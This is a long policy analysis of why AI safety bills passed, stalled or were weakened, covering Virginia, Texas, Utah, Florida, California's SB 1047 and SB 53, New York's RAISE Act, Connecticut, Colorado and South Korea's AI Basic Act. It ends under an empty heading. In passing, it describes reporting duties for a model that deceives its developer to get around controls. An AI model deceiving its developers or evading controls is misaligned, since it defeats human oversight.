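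In 2025 Virginia had a Republican governor, Glenn Youngkin, and narrow Democratic majorities in both chambers. Delegate Michelle Maldonado, a Democrat, sponsored HB 2094, which set requirements for companies that developed or used "high-risk" AI systems. It was a general AI bill much like Colorado's 2024 law. VPAP's *HB2094* (2025) shows that it passed the House 51–47 and the Senate 21–19, margins about as thin as the Democratic majorities. The House then accepted the Senate's changes 52–46.

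Youngkin vetoed the bill on March 24, 2025. In his message, *Governor's Veto* (2025), he called it a burdensome framework that would fall hardest on small firms and startups, and argued that existing laws already covered discrimination and privacy. The House sustained the veto on April 2. An override would have required about 15 more House votes than the bill had ever received.

Interest groups had attacked the bill from opposite directions. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2025) asked Youngkin to veto it the day the Senate passed it. EPIC, a privacy group, objected in *Virginia Governor Vetoes Weak AI Legislation* (2025) that exemptions would have made the bill almost meaningless in practice. Even so, the veto is the clearest state example of a governor stopping an AI bill passed by a legislature that the other party controlled.

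Democrats then won the governorship in November 2025 and enlarged their House majority, but no version of HB 2094 became law in 2026 under the new governor, Abigail Spanberger. This suggests that Youngkin had not been the only obstacle. The House technology committee, which had approved HB 2094 a year earlier, put off most of the year's AI bills until 2027 or dropped them.

#### The chair's three tests

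The committee's chair, Democrat Cliff Hayes, set three conditions for AI bills. VPM News' *Most artificial intelligence legislation in Virginia was tabled until 2027* (2026) reported that a bill could not conflict with the state's consumer data law, cost the state much, or conflict with Trump's December 2025 order threatening states' broadband money. Hayes said some of his own bills had not met these conditions.

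Several of the postponed bills had support in both parties or had already passed the Senate. Maldonado's bill would have limited chatbots that encourage self-harm. The committee also postponed Republican senator Tara Durant's similar bill to protect minors. According to the Virginia House of Delegates' *Communications, Technology and Innovation Committee Agenda* (2026), it used a voice vote, which leaves no record of how each member voted. Binder found disagreement between chambers to be a major cause of gridlock in Congress, and Virginia's two chambers disagreed even though one party controlled both.

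The AI bills that became law mostly required the government to study or plan. Williams Mullen's *General Assembly “Hot Topic” Bills* (2026) lists a law requiring a state commission to report by November 1, 2026 on independent organizations that could check AI models for risks of injury and property damage. Another calls for guidance on AI in schools. A bill that would have required AI developers to disclose information about their models failed. As in the federal defense bill, duties on public bodies passed more easily than duties on companies.

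Democrats gave different reasons for the delay. Senator Saddam Salim, who sponsored a bill on health insurers' use of AI, first described the concerns about federal money as real. He later said in Cardinal News' *AI bills faced a logjam in the General Assembly* (2026) that legislators were using the order as a "smoke screen" for moving slowly. Hayes, who has worked in technology management for 30 years, also thought many of the bills were premature and technically unsound. Spanberger's office said it was working with sponsors to account for the threat to broadband money and the governor's goal of making Virginia the best state for business.

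The two sessions differed in more than party control. No federal order threatened Virginia's funding during the 2025 session. Legislators may also have found HB 2094 easier to support if they expected a Republican governor to veto it, since nobody would then have to comply with it, but there is no direct evidence for that motive. The Virginia case does show that replacing the opposing governor was not enough to get a broad AI bill enacted.

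### How the threat to broadband money works

The money comes from the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment program, a federal fund for extending internet service. Virginia's allocation is close to $1.5 billion, and Hayes estimated that more than $800 million of it was at risk. That is the money left after the state pays for its internet connections, and Virginia could spend it on purposes such as filling gaps in mobile phone coverage.

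A threat this large can stop a bill even if legislators think the government probably won't carry it out. For example, a delegate might think Virginia has a 20 percent chance of losing the $800 million if it passes no AI law and a 25 percent chance if it passes a chatbot law. The chatbot law would then raise the expected loss by 5 percent of $800 million, or $40 million, and few delegates would spend that much on a chatbot rule.

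Salim argued that this difference was small because the administration was already cutting Virginia's funding regardless of what the legislature did. If passing the law raises the risk of losing the grant only from 20 to 21 percent, its expected cost falls to $8 million. Virginia could also sue to recover the money, which reduces the expected cost further. Neither he nor Hayes could know the real probabilities, and a chair who would be blamed for losing the grant has reason to assume the worst.

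The administration had carried out little of the threat by mid-2026. In June, *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News, found no indication that it had withheld money from any state over an AI law. The Justice Department sued over Colorado's law, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). In July the Federal Trade Commission sought comment on a proposed statement that federal rules could override laws like Colorado's. The privacy group EPIC responded that the commission has no such power.

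The effect across all states is hard to see. States that had passed AI laws by July 2026 had an average of $742 million in broadband money, against $921 million for the others, which is what one would expect if the threat worked. But California had not yet acted, and Brennen expected it to. Moving that one large state to the other group would narrow the gap to about $780 million against $874 million. (Brennen's article assigns these last two figures to the wrong groups.)

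By July 1, 2026, 29 states had passed AI laws that year, compared with 39 by the same date in 2025, while the number of laws fell only from 121 to 109. The order may have deterred hesitant states but not active ones. However, up to four states in the ten-state drop had no regular session in 2026, so the order may account for only part of the decline.

The federal threat to state AI laws could shrink in 2027. On November 19, 2026, Trahan published a revised plan for her House bill that calls for "floor preemption", which would keep state laws that are more protective than the federal one. Her plan alone would not stop the administration from withholding grants.

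### Republican states: Texas, Utah and Florida

States where Republicans hold the governorship and both legislative chambers have passed many AI laws, but none on AI safety. In three of these states, bills have been narrowed or have stalled.

Texas passed a fairly narrow AI law, HB 149, in 2025. Bloomberg Government's *AI Bills Stall in GOP States Despite Lingering Safety Concerns* (2026) reported that it requires state agencies to tell people when they are dealing with AI, bans collecting biometric identifiers without consent, and restricts using generative AI to make sexual material involving children. Its Republican sponsor, Giovanni Capriglione, thought that banning specific things nobody wants AI to do was more effective than addressing what it "could theoretically do". He doubted that the White House would object to the law.

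Under Capriglione's distinction, AI safety bills are in the disfavored group because they mostly concern disasters that have not happened. This preference could weaken or block them in a Republican state without any pressure from Washington. Texas passed its law before Trump's order, so the order can't explain why the law was narrow.

The White House intervened directly in Utah, warning the state against a bill from Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative. The bill would have required AI companies to publish plans for safety and for protecting children, which made it closer to an AI safety bill than the Texas law is. It had not passed when the session ended on March 6, 2026. Bloomberg Government reported that Utah passed none of the several AI bills it debated, but *Most states are regulating AI despite President Trump's opposition to state-level laws* (2026) describes several narrower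 AI bills that did pass, so the legislature was still willing to regulate some uses of AI.

The warning also had an effect in Virginia, where Maldonado had thought her chatbot bill was probably safe because Trump's order exempted child safety laws. After the White House objected to a child safety measure in a Republican state, she trusted the exemption less. An intervention in one state can thus discourage legislators in states that the White House never contacts.

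It is harder to prove that the warning killed Fiefia's bill, because most state AI bills fail, including many that the White House ignores. Brad Carson, whose group campaigns for AI regulation, told Bloomberg Government that people at a "choke point", such as a governor or speaker, "get cowed and intimidated". Fiefia supported a federal standard but rejected "silencing states" in the meantime. He expected to return with a bill, perhaps a stronger one.

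Florida's obstacle was a disagreement between two Republicans. Governor Ron DeSantis promoted limits on AI systems' use of people's names and likenesses without their consent, while House Speaker Danny Perez preferred to leave regulation to the federal government. A separate bill requiring parental consent for minors to use certain chatbots had sat in a House committee for almost two months. By March 11, two days before the session's scheduled end, DeSantis's proposals had made little progress in the House. In Virginia in 2025, by contrast, the legislature wanted a bill and the governor did not. Republicans controlled Florida's government, but Perez could still block bills in the House, and his preference for federal rules gave him a reason to do so.

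Not all Republicans followed the White House. In Illinois, almost every Republican legislator voted for the frontier safety bill, which mandated outside audits and passed nearly unanimously. They were in the minority and could not have stopped it. In Utah, Republicans had the votes to decide whether Fiefia's bill passed, so the White House had more reason to press them. A Republican legislator's vote on AI safety may therefore depend on whether it is likely to be decisive, which makes near-unanimous votes in Democratic states a poor guide to how a Republican legislature would act.

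### What a comparison of fifty states can identify

Comparing states can show that party control correlates with certain kinds of law, but it is much weaker evidence that party control causes those laws, because Democratic and Republican states differ in other ways too. Brookings' *Why AI policy thrives in some states and fades in others* found that New York, California, Illinois, Maryland, New Jersey and Washington all had relatively young populations, strong public finances and Democratic control. Only three states have AI safety laws, and all three are among these six.

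Comparing how often Democratic and Republican trifectas pass AI laws can mislead if the two groups of states also differ in funding. Suppose party control has no effect, and a well-funded state has a 50 percent chance of passing an AI law while any other state has a 10 percent chance. If 12 of the 16 Democratic trifectas and 6 of the 23 Republican trifectas are well funded, the Democratic states would pass about 6.4 laws on average, a rate of 40 percent, and the Republican states about 4.7, a rate of 20 percent. Democratic control would appear to double the chance of a law, although the whole difference would come from funding.

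Comparing only states with similar budgets would fix this, but it would leave too few states in each group. For example, there are few poor Democratic trifectas to compare with the poor Republican ones. Matching states on legislative staff or AI industry raises the same problem. California has a large professional legislature and many AI companies, and no other state matches it on both. Its legislators have expertise and a reason to regulate, but the companies also have a reason to lobby against them.

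Data on individual bills help somewhat because they let researchers compare bills within the same state. Kim's 2025 dissertation, *Artificial Intelligence Policy under Uncertainty*, examined more than 600 state AI bills from 2017 to 2025. Bills were significantly more likely to pass when the sponsor's party held both the legislative majority and the governorship. This is probably the best statistical evidence from the states that divided government impedes AI legislation, since majority sponsors lose that advantage when the governor is from the other party. But majority sponsors under unified government may choose bills that their governor already supports, and those would pass more often anyway.

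Kim also found that bills with more cosponsors did better, the opposite of what Khan and colleagues reported for Congress. In Kim's study, bills were less likely to pass in states with larger economies, while Parinandi and colleagues found that larger economies made adoption more likely. Kim's study and theirs cover different years and ask different questions. A rich state can pass more laws while rejecting a larger share of its bills, because its legislators introduce so many.

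A better test is to compare states where party control changed with states where it stayed the same, before and after the change. This would remove the effects of a state's lasting wealth and industry, and of national events such as Trump's order if they affected all the states alike. That last condition matters because, as Virginia shows, states differ in how much money they have at risk and how willing they are to risk it. There is almost no data yet for applying this method to AI safety laws, since only three exist and none followed a recent switch from divided to unified government.

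## Vetoed and weakened bills in states run by one party

California, New York, Connecticut and Colorado had Democratic governors and Democratic majorities in both chambers from 2024 through 2026. Divided government therefore cannot explain why AI bills failed or lost provisions in those states, though it could have caused Virginia's veto in 2025. Republicans in the four states had too few votes to block a bill on their own, so the decisive disagreements were among Democrats.

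### SB 1047 in the legislature

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. It applied to AI models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, using computing power that cost more than $100 million. The version that passed, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), would have required developers to write a safety protocol before training began and to be able to shut the model down promptly. Before releasing a model, they would have had to assess whether it could cause a "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. The bill would have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm. From 2026, an outside auditor would have checked their compliance every year.

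Legislators amended the bill ten times, and some of the changes made it stricter. In June the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection proposed removing an exemption from some of the duties and requiring outside audits starting in 2028. The final version required the audits starting in 2026.

The main concessions came on August 15, when the Assembly's appropriations committee approved the bill with amendments from Wiener. The committee had put the bill on its suspense file, a list of costly bills that it decides on together, usually without debate. Nathan Calvin, who worked for one of the bill's sponsors, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, lists the changes in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*. Developers now had to take "reasonable care" to prevent critical harm, the usual standard in negligence cases, instead of giving "reasonable assurance" against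 it. The attorney general could seek civil penalties only for violations that caused harm or an imminent threat. The amendments also removed a planned state agency, the Frontier Model Division, and the threat of perjury charges for false certifications.

In exchange, developers had to publish redacted versions of their safety protocols and audit reports, and auditors who lied faced penalties. In *Guide to SB 1047*, the blogger thezvi wrote that many of the changes were clear improvements and that others modestly weakened the bill. He credited Anthropic, which had written that it would support the bill if legislators amended it, with many of the changes.

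Opposition to the bill grew from 3 percent of floor votes in May to about a quarter in August, even though the August amendments softened the bill. According to Plural Policy's *SB 1047*, nobody voted against it in three Senate committees, and the Senate passed it 32–1 in May. Assembly committees approved it 8–0, 9–1 and 11–3. The Assembly passed it 48–16 on August 28, and the Senate accepted the Assembly's changes 30–9 the next day.

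Democrats held 62 of the Assembly's 80 seats, so at least 14 of them voted no or did not vote. Not voting has the same effect as voting no, because a bill needs 41 votes however many members take part. *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly*, from Senator Scott Wiener's office, called the vote bipartisan, which implies that at least one Republican voted yes.

The Assembly vote was also too small to override a veto. An override takes two-thirds of each chamber's members, or 27 senators and 54 Assembly members. The Senate had three votes to spare, and the Assembly was six short. The legislature had not overridden a veto in more than four decades and did not override this one.

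### Opposition from companies and Democrats in Congress

*California's governor vetoes controversial AI safety bill* (Brice, 2024) described an intense lobbying campaign by the technology industry, which feared that without a federal law, the bill would become a national standard. According to Roll Call (2024), opponents included Google, the open-source organization Mozilla and eight of California's Democrats in Congress. Andrew Ng, a Stanford professor and former Google executive, told KQED that the bill wrongly regulated a technology instead of its harmful uses. He also thought that discouraging companies from releasing open models would leave outside researchers with fewer systems to study.

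The eight Democrats, including Zoe Lofgren, Anna Eshoo and Ro Khanna, wrote to Newsom on August 15. Those three represented parts of Silicon Valley, so local interests could explain their position better than party does. Former House Speaker Nancy Pelosi also opposed the bill. In a statement from the House Science Committee Democrats (2024), Lofgren praised the veto and argued that the federal government should handle the issue, since Congress and the administration were "both moving on AI governance". Congress has not enacted an AI safety law in the two years since.

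Companies also lobbied against general AI bills. In 2024, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a Democratic Assembly member, sponsored a bill against AI discrimination in housing, finance, insurance and health care. KQED reported that its opponents included Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, which had hired its first Sacramento lobbyist that spring. The Senate's appropriations committee narrowed the bill to employment, and Bauer-Kahan withdrew it because existing state rulemaking already covered much of what was left.

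### Newsom's reasons

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on September 29, 2024. In his message to the Senate, Newsom (2024) objected mainly to the bill's threshold. He argued that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill put strict standards on even the basic functions of a large model, regardless of whether it was used in a risky setting or for critical decisions.

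He objected to this type of bill but not to state regulation of AI. He rejected two arguments that opponents often make, agreeing with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting and accepting that a California-only approach might well be justified if Congress did nothing. He also noted that he had signed more than a dozen bills on specific AI risks in the previous 30 days.

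A year later, Newsom signed SB 53, which also applies to models that took more than 10^26 operations to train and reserves most of its duties for the richest companies. His signature suggests that he did not consider a size threshold unacceptable in itself.

The objection could still have been sincere, because a badly drawn threshold does more damage when the duties are heavy. A company loses a few weeks of staff time if it has to publish an unnecessary safety plan, but far more if it has to hold back a harmless model or defend a damages suit over it. But on this reading the weight of the duties decided the matter, and the industry was fighting the same duties. Newsom opened his message by noting that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies.

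### SB 53 and the audit bills of 2026

After the veto, Newsom convened a working group of experts to design a framework for regulating frontier models, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025). Wiener's next bill, SB 53, began in 2025 with little more than whistleblower protections and a plan for a public computing cluster. The Senate approved that version 37–0. In July, after the working group had reported, Wiener added safety duties, including outside audits from 2030, but he had dropped the audits by September. Bloomberg Law's *Newsom Signs First-in-US AI Safety Disclosure Requirements* (2025) reported that he had tailored the bill to win Newsom's support. Anthropic also endorsed the bill.

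Newsom signed SB 53 on September 29, 2025, exactly a year after the veto. Large developers must publish a framework describing how they manage catastrophic risks. The law also creates a channel for reporting critical safety incidents to the state's emergency services office and requires the state technology department to recommend updates to the law every year (Office of the Governor of California, 2025).

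In 2026 legislators returned to audits with two bills. One was SB 813, by Democratic senator Jerry McNerney. The law firm Pillsbury thought the original 2025 version might let a company defend itself in court by pointing to a certificate from an approved private body. By January 2026 the bill would have created a state commission on AI standards and safety, according to the California Senate Rules Committee (2026). FastDemocracy's *SB 813* records that the Senate passed it 31–7.

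The final version has neither the commission nor the legal defense. GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces the text, which requires an existing agency to set criteria by January 2028 for designating "independent verification organizations" to assess AI risks. Developers may choose whether to hire one. A court may consider an audit as evidence, but not as decisive.

The Senate accepted this version 37–0. McNerney already had ten more votes than he needed in January, so he probably didn't give up the commission to win over senators. The cost of a new agency, the industry's views and the governor's preferences are more likely reasons.

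Bauer-Kahan's AB 1405 sets up a state registry of AI auditors, with standards for their independence and integrity, according to CIO Dive. The California Senate Committee on Appropriations (2025) reported that an earlier version would have cost the state $5 million to $10 million a year. Newsom signed both bills on September 9, 2026, and MLex's *California enacts AI bills setting new standards for third-party audits* (2026) quotes him as saying that AI's potential consequences "demand sustained action from every level of government".

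| | SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | SB 53, law in 2025 | SB 813 and AB 1405, law in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | More than 10^26 operations and $100 million in computing power | More than 10^26 operations, with most duties only for developers earning over $500 million a year | None, since the bills mainly regulate auditors |
| Audits | Every year from 2026 | None | Voluntary |
| Shutdown | Developers must be able to shut a model down | No requirement | No requirement |
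| Release | Banned if the risk of critical harm is unreasonable | No ban | No ban |
| Liability | Attorney general can sue for damages, including punitive damages | Attorney general can seek fines | None merely for missing a standard |
| Largest fines for developers | 10 percent of the cost of training computation, then 30 percent | $1 million per violation | None |

SB 53's fines are smaller than SB 1047's but can apply to more kinds of violations. For a model that cost $100 million to train, SB 1047 allowed a $10 million fine for a first violation, ten times the $1 million allowed under SB 53. But after the August amendments, SB 1047's fine applied only if the violation caused harm or an imminent threat, while SB 53's can follow a simple failure to publish or report. SB 1047's expected fine was therefore larger only if a violation had more than a 10 percent chance of meeting that condition,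 or more than a 1 percent chance for a model that cost $1 billion. The two bills differ more in the duties they impose and in the damages that could follow a disaster.

### Vetoes as bargaining

In Krehbiel's model, legislators know exactly what an executive will accept, so they never send a bill that a veto would kill. California's legislature did send such a bill. *Veto Bargaining* (2000), political scientist Charles Cameron's study of American presidents after the Second World War, explains such cases by arguing that legislators are uncertain about the president's limits and learn about them from vetoes and threats. Cameron found that vetoes were rare overall but much more common for major bills under divided government. Most of the veto's influence came through threats, after which Congress usually made concessions and the president usually signed.

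Suppose that, on the earlier 0-to-10 scale, current law is at 1 and legislators want 7. They think there is a 40 percent chance that the governor wants 4 and will sign anything up to 7, and a 60 percent chance that the governor wants 2.5 and will sign nothing above 4. A bill at 4 is certain to pass and leaves them 3 points short of their goal. A bill at 7 achieves their goal if the governor signs it but leaves them 6 points short after a veto, for an average of 3.6 points short. If they have only one chance, they should send the bill at 4.

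If legislators can try again a year later, they should instead send the strong bill first, even though they expect a veto. Settling for 4 leaves them 3 points short in each of two years, a total of 6. If they start with 7 and the governor signs, the total is 0. If the governor vetoes it, which happens 60 percent of the time, they are 6 points short in the first year and 3 in the second, after passing a bill at 4. The average total is 0.6 × 9, or 5.4. A veto can therefore happen without divided government or a mistake.

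A governor can also exploit the legislators' uncertainty. One who wants 4 but would accept 7 can veto a bill at 7, which may convince legislators that 4 is the limit and lead them to pass a bill at 4 a year later. Cameron argued that presidents sometimes use vetoes to build this kind of reputation. Legislators who expect such a veto may pass a bill at 4 in the first place. The governors with the most bargaining power may therefore never need to veto a bill, and a count of vetoes would miss their influence.

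SB 1047 and SB 53 fit this pattern well. Newsom had not publicly committed to signing or vetoing SB 1047 before the legislature's final vote. His veto message and working group then showed what he might sign, and Wiener wrote SB 53 to match. Nobody outside Newsom's office can tell whether he would have signed something stronger. The working group also produced the evidence he had asked for, so he may have changed his mind about the risks instead of holding out for a bill he liked better.

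### New York's RAISE Act before and after the governor's changes

In New York, Governor Kathy Hochul, a Democrat, weakened an AI safety bill without vetoing it. Legislators passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, with well over two-thirds of each chamber in favor. Hochul signed it in December after negotiating changes with its sponsors. New York governors often make such changes through chapter amendments, under which the governor signs the bill as passed and legislators promise to amend it in the next session. The legislature enacted the agreed changes in 2026.

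| | As passed in June 2025 | As agreed at signing in December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Companies covered | Those that had spent more than $100 million on computing power to train frontier models | Frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue |
| Release | Banned if the risk of critical harm is unreasonable | No ban |
| Safety incidents | Report within 72 hours | Report within 72 hours |
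| Largest fines | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Oversight | Attorney general | Attorney general and a new office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Start | 90 days after signing | January 1, 2027 |

The original fines equal SB 1047's percentages applied to a model that cost $100 million to train, and Hochul's changes cut them by 90 percent. The amended law does not cover a startup that spends $200 million on training but earns only $50 million a year. Its later start date gave developers more than nine extra months to prepare. New York kept a much shorter deadline for reporting incidents than California's SB 53, which normally allows 15 days. The new office gives the state a regulator that the legislature's version lacked.

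Hochul's changes replaced much of the bill with provisions like those in SB 53, so developers would not face two different systems. That was a reasonable goal, and the largest companies also wanted this if they had to accept state rules at all. She signed about a week after Trump's order against state AI laws, which may have made a law resembling California's seem safer. Each of these motives would have favored the same changes, so the outcome does not show which mattered most.

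### Connecticut and Colorado

The main disputes in Connecticut and Colorado were over general AI bills that dealt mostly with discrimination and consumer protection. These disputes show how Democratic governors treat AI regulation, but they are weaker evidence about AI safety legislation.

In Connecticut, Senator James Maroney, a Democrat, got broad AI bills through the state Senate in 2024 and 2025. Governor Ned Lamont, also a Democrat, opposed them because he feared that a small state acting alone would drive away business. In 2024 he threatened a veto, and House leaders did not call a vote. The same thing happened in 2025, even though Maroney had removed much of the bill. In 2026 Connecticut enacted a narrower AI law that protects whistleblowers at frontier developers, though this is not enough to make it an AI safety law.

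Lamont's opposition was decisive even though Democrats had enough seats to override him. In 2025 they held 25 of 36 Senate seats and 102 of 151 House seats, one more in each chamber than an override requires. Republicans in Kansas and Kentucky have similar majorities and regularly override their Democratic governors. Connecticut's Democrats would have had to vote almost unanimously against the leader of their own party on an issue few voters were following. A governor's veto can therefore be harder to override under unified government than under divided government, the opposite of what the usual claim about AI bills suggests.

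Colorado's governor, Jared Polis, signed the state's AI Act in May 2024 but published his reservations and urged legislators to revise it before it was due to take effect in February 2026. The act required companies that built or used high-risk systems to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. An attempt to amend it failed in 2025. Legislators tried again in a special session that August, but talks broke down over how to divide liability between developers and the businesses that use their software. They instead postponed the start to June 30, 2026.

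In 2026, before that date, legislators replaced the act with a narrower one, so the duties in the 2024 act never applied to anyone. The new law, which takes effect in January 2027, relies mainly on telling people when software influences an important decision about them, and drops much of the original system for managing risk. A count of enacted laws would record Colorado as a success in 2024. Comparing the bill as introduced with the bill as signed would miss nearly all of the weakening, because it happened after the governor signed.

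### Lost protections and corrected mistakes

People who agreed that AI needed rules disagreed about whether weakening these bills did any harm. After Newsom's veto, Economic Security California Action said in *Veto of Popular AI Safety Legislation Ignores Overwhelming Public Support* (2024) that the country had lost its best chance at responsible guardrails. The California Chamber of Commerce (CalChamber, 2024) said that promoting AI safety was critical but that SB 1047 "missed the mark in key ways" and would have stifled innovation. Both groups had lobbied on the bill, so comparing individual provisions is more informative than comparing their verdicts.

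Some of the provisions that Wiener removed in August 2024 were plainly flawed, and he could drop them without making the bill less protective. Developers would have had to specify their safety tests before training, when they could not yet know what the model would be able to do. The final bill instead had them record the tests before release. An earlier draft also required cloud providers to charge uniform prices, which had little to do with catastrophes.

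Outside audits are the clearest loss. California dropped them twice, first by veto and then while drafting SB 53. Illinois has since made them mandatory and OpenAI has promised access to outside evaluators, so they were workable in principle. They may still have been premature in 2024, when few organizations could perform them and no state had standards for auditors. SB 813 and AB 1405 address the shortage of auditors. If the agency takes until 2028 to write its criteria, the first yearly reports from designated organizations cannot arrive before 2029.

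SB 53 also has weaker incident reporting rules than SB 1047. SB 1047 would have made developers report within 72 hours if a model acted on its own, beyond what a user had requested, in a way that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. SB 53 mostly requires a report only after a death or injury, a catastrophe, or a model deceiving its developer to get around controls. Nobody was hurt in the break-in at Hugging Face, for example. SB 1047's definition would have come closer to covering it, although lawyers could have argued over whether the break-in increased the risk of critical harm.

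Newsom's warning about a false sense of security also applies to the law he signed. SB 53 has companies publish their own safety frameworks but doesn't require outside auditors to check whether they follow them. The attorney general can fine a company that violates its framework, but only after learning of the violation, perhaps from a whistleblower. People who read a published framework could easily feel safer than the customers of an audited company.

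The shutdown requirement is harder to judge. It was simple to meet for a model that runs only on its developer's computers, and SB 1047 did not require developers to switch off copies outside their control. Republican senator John Kennedy's shutdown bill suggests that the idea was not too extreme for legislators outside California. Rand Paul's objection to the scope of Kennedy's bill would have applied less to SB 1047, which had a numerical threshold.

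The veto of SB 1047 did more to weaken California's AI law than to delay it. SB 53 took effect in January 2026, the same month that SB 1047's audits and its fines for harmful violations would have begun. California therefore went about a year without SB 1047's other duties, but it will remain without the stronger provisions unless a later law restores them. California's voluntary audit system so far fits Krehbiel's model, which predicts that a modest first law makes a stronger one harder to pass.

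Illinois's audit requirement may partly make up for the lack of one in California. The large developers do business in all three states with AI safety laws, so an audit that Illinois requires can reveal problems in models that Californians use. California's lack of required audits therefore matters less in practice than one would conclude from comparing its bills, provided that Illinois enforces its law and Congress does not preempt it with weaker federal rules.

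## Divided governments that passed AI laws: South Korea and Taiwan

In South Korea and Taiwan, legislatures controlled by the president's opponents passed national AI laws while fighting the executive over much larger matters. These are the strongest counterexamples to the claim that divided government blocks AI legislation. How much they count against the narrower claim that it blocks AI safety bills depends on what the two laws require, and South Korea's requires much more than Taiwan's.

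### South Korea's vote during a presidential crisis

In the April 2024 election, the Democratic Party and its satellite party won 175 of the National Assembly's 300 seats. President Yoon Suk Yeol's conservative People Power Party won 108. With smaller parties, the opposition had 192 votes, eight short of the number needed to override a veto if every member voted. Yoon vetoed more than 20 opposition bills. On December 3 he declared martial law. The Assembly voted it down within hours and impeached him on December 14.

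Twelve days later the same Assembly passed the AI Basic Act with 260 votes in favor, one against and three abstentions, as Asia Business Daily's *Passage of AI Basic Act and Abolition of Dantong Act* reported. Since only 192 members came from outside Yoon's party, at least 68 of its 108 members must have voted yes. The next day the opposition also impeached the acting president, Han Duck-soo.

According to IAPP, Han's successor, Choi Sang-mok, had 15 days from January 10 to promulgate or veto the bill. A veto was a real possibility, because Han had vetoed six opposition bills a week before the AI vote. Choi did not veto it, and it became law on January 21, 2025.

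The two parties reached their agreement before the crisis. Their policy chiefs had settled on the bill on November 13, according to Asia Business Daily's *AI Basic Act and Mobile Phone Subsidy Law Abolition Bill*, and a subcommittee approved it eight days later. The science committee approved it unanimously on November 26, a week before martial law, according to the law firm Yulchon. The deal survived the collapse of relations between the parties that followed.

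South Korea's efforts to pass an AI law failed under both unified and divided government before succeeding under the latter. OECD's *Basic Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) dates the first bill to July 2020. Democrats held both the presidency and the Assembly until May 2022 but passed no AI law in those 22 months. Two years of divided government followed, and the pending bill died when the Assembly's term ended in May 2024. Factors other than party control also changed before a law passed, most obviously the release of ChatGPT and the adoption of the EU's AI Act, which Asia Business Daily thought had given the Korean bill momentum.

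### Nineteen bills and four disputes

The science committee combined 19 bills from both parties into one, which it sent forward as its own. This is ordinary Korean procedure, but it helps avoid the kind of rivalry over credit that reportedly kept the DEFIANCE Act off the House floor in Washington. Members of both parties in Seoul could claim to have written the law, and they did. Asia Business Daily's *Jo Incheol* reported one Democrat's statement that the act had started with his bill and would help his city, Gwangju, become an AI hub.

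Some of the bills would have banned certain uses of AI outright, and companies complained of excessive regulation. The subcommittee settled the dispute by dropping this "prohibited AI" category, but it kept duties for "high-impact" AI.

Three more disputes came up on December 17 in the Legislation and Judiciary Committee, the last stop before the floor, and Asia Business Daily's *AI Basic Act Passes Judiciary Committee* described each one:

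- Kim Yong-min, a Democrat, objected that the act exempted AI used for defense or national security and let the president define the exemption by decree. Someone had tracked legislators' locations during the martial law episode, he said, and AI could be used that way again. Yoo Sang-im, the science minister, replied that a separate law could deal with defense.
- Park Jun-tae of the People Power Party objected to the ministry's power to investigate suspected violations, which he said had not been in the original bills. The power stayed in.
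- An official from the culture ministry wanted developers of generative AI to disclose lists of their training data. Kim Hyun, a Democrat, called this unacceptable, and Yoo said that Han had already settled the matter within the government that morning.

The first of these disputes, over defense, was the most dangerous to the bill because it involved the most partisan subject in the country. The committee moved the bill forward by postponing the question, which is still open. Kim Dong-won (2026), in *AI legislation to put amending existing laws first*, reported that in November 2026 the presidential committee on AI strategy was only beginning to plan a defense law. In the copyright dispute, a Democrat and a conservative minister sided together against another ministry, so the parties did not divide along the usual line.

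### What the Korean act requires

The act supports the AI industry and places three sets of duties on companies. The Ministry of Science and ICT (2024) listed the support first: research funding, training data, data centers, industrial clusters, help for small firms and programs to train specialists. *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025), from ITIF, a Washington think tank that favors light regulation, called the act the first national law to combine strategy, industrial policy and regulation.

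The duty that matters most for AI safety is in Article 32. It applies to a system that meets three conditions, which Yoon Hyun-sung (2026), in *Another look at Korea's AI Basic Act*, set out as follows:

1. Training took at least 10^26 operations in total.
2. The system uses the most advanced technology.
3. It could pose a grave risk to people's basic rights.

A company with such a system must identify, assess and reduce its risks and keep monitoring it. The first condition uses the same number as California's SB 1047 and SB 53. The other two leave room for judgment, which the government used. *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* (Jie, 2026) reported that officials believed no existing model anywhere met all the criteria when the act took effect on January 22, 2026.

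High-impact AI is a broader category, much closer to Colorado's "high-risk" systems. CSET's English text of the *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* lists ten areas, including nuclear safety, medical devices, hiring, loans and student assessment, and lets the president add others by decree. Companies must plan for risks, provide human oversight and keep records. But here too the government thought no Korean service yet qualified, because it read the category as covering only systems that act without human intervention. Self-driving cars that need no human driver in normal operation might be the first to qualify.

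That left the transparency duties as the only ones with much immediate effect. Companies must tell users in advance when a service relies on generative or high-impact AI, and must clearly label deepfakes and other realistic output. They can mark less deceptive material with hidden metadata.

The largest fine under South Korea's law is 30 million won, about $20,000. California's SB 53 allows a fine fifty times larger for each violation. Cooley (2026), a law firm, lists the grounds for a fine as failing to notify users, failing to appoint a representative in Korea, and defying a corrective order or an inspection. A developer that skipped its risk assessment would therefore be fined only if the ministry ordered it to comply and it refused. The ministry's one stronger power is to order the suspension of a service that threatens safety.

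Nearly all the companies that build the largest models are foreign, so enforcing the law against them depends on being able to reach them. According to *South Korea AI Basic Act*, the International Trade Administration's guide for American exporters, a foreign company without a Korean office must appoint a representative if it earned at least 1 trillion won ($662 million) in the previous year, earned 10 billion won from AI services, or had a million daily users in Korea. The guide also describes a grace period of at least a year in which the ministry will generally not investigate or fine anyone, except in cases of serious harm such as deaths or human rights violations.

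### The first year, under one party

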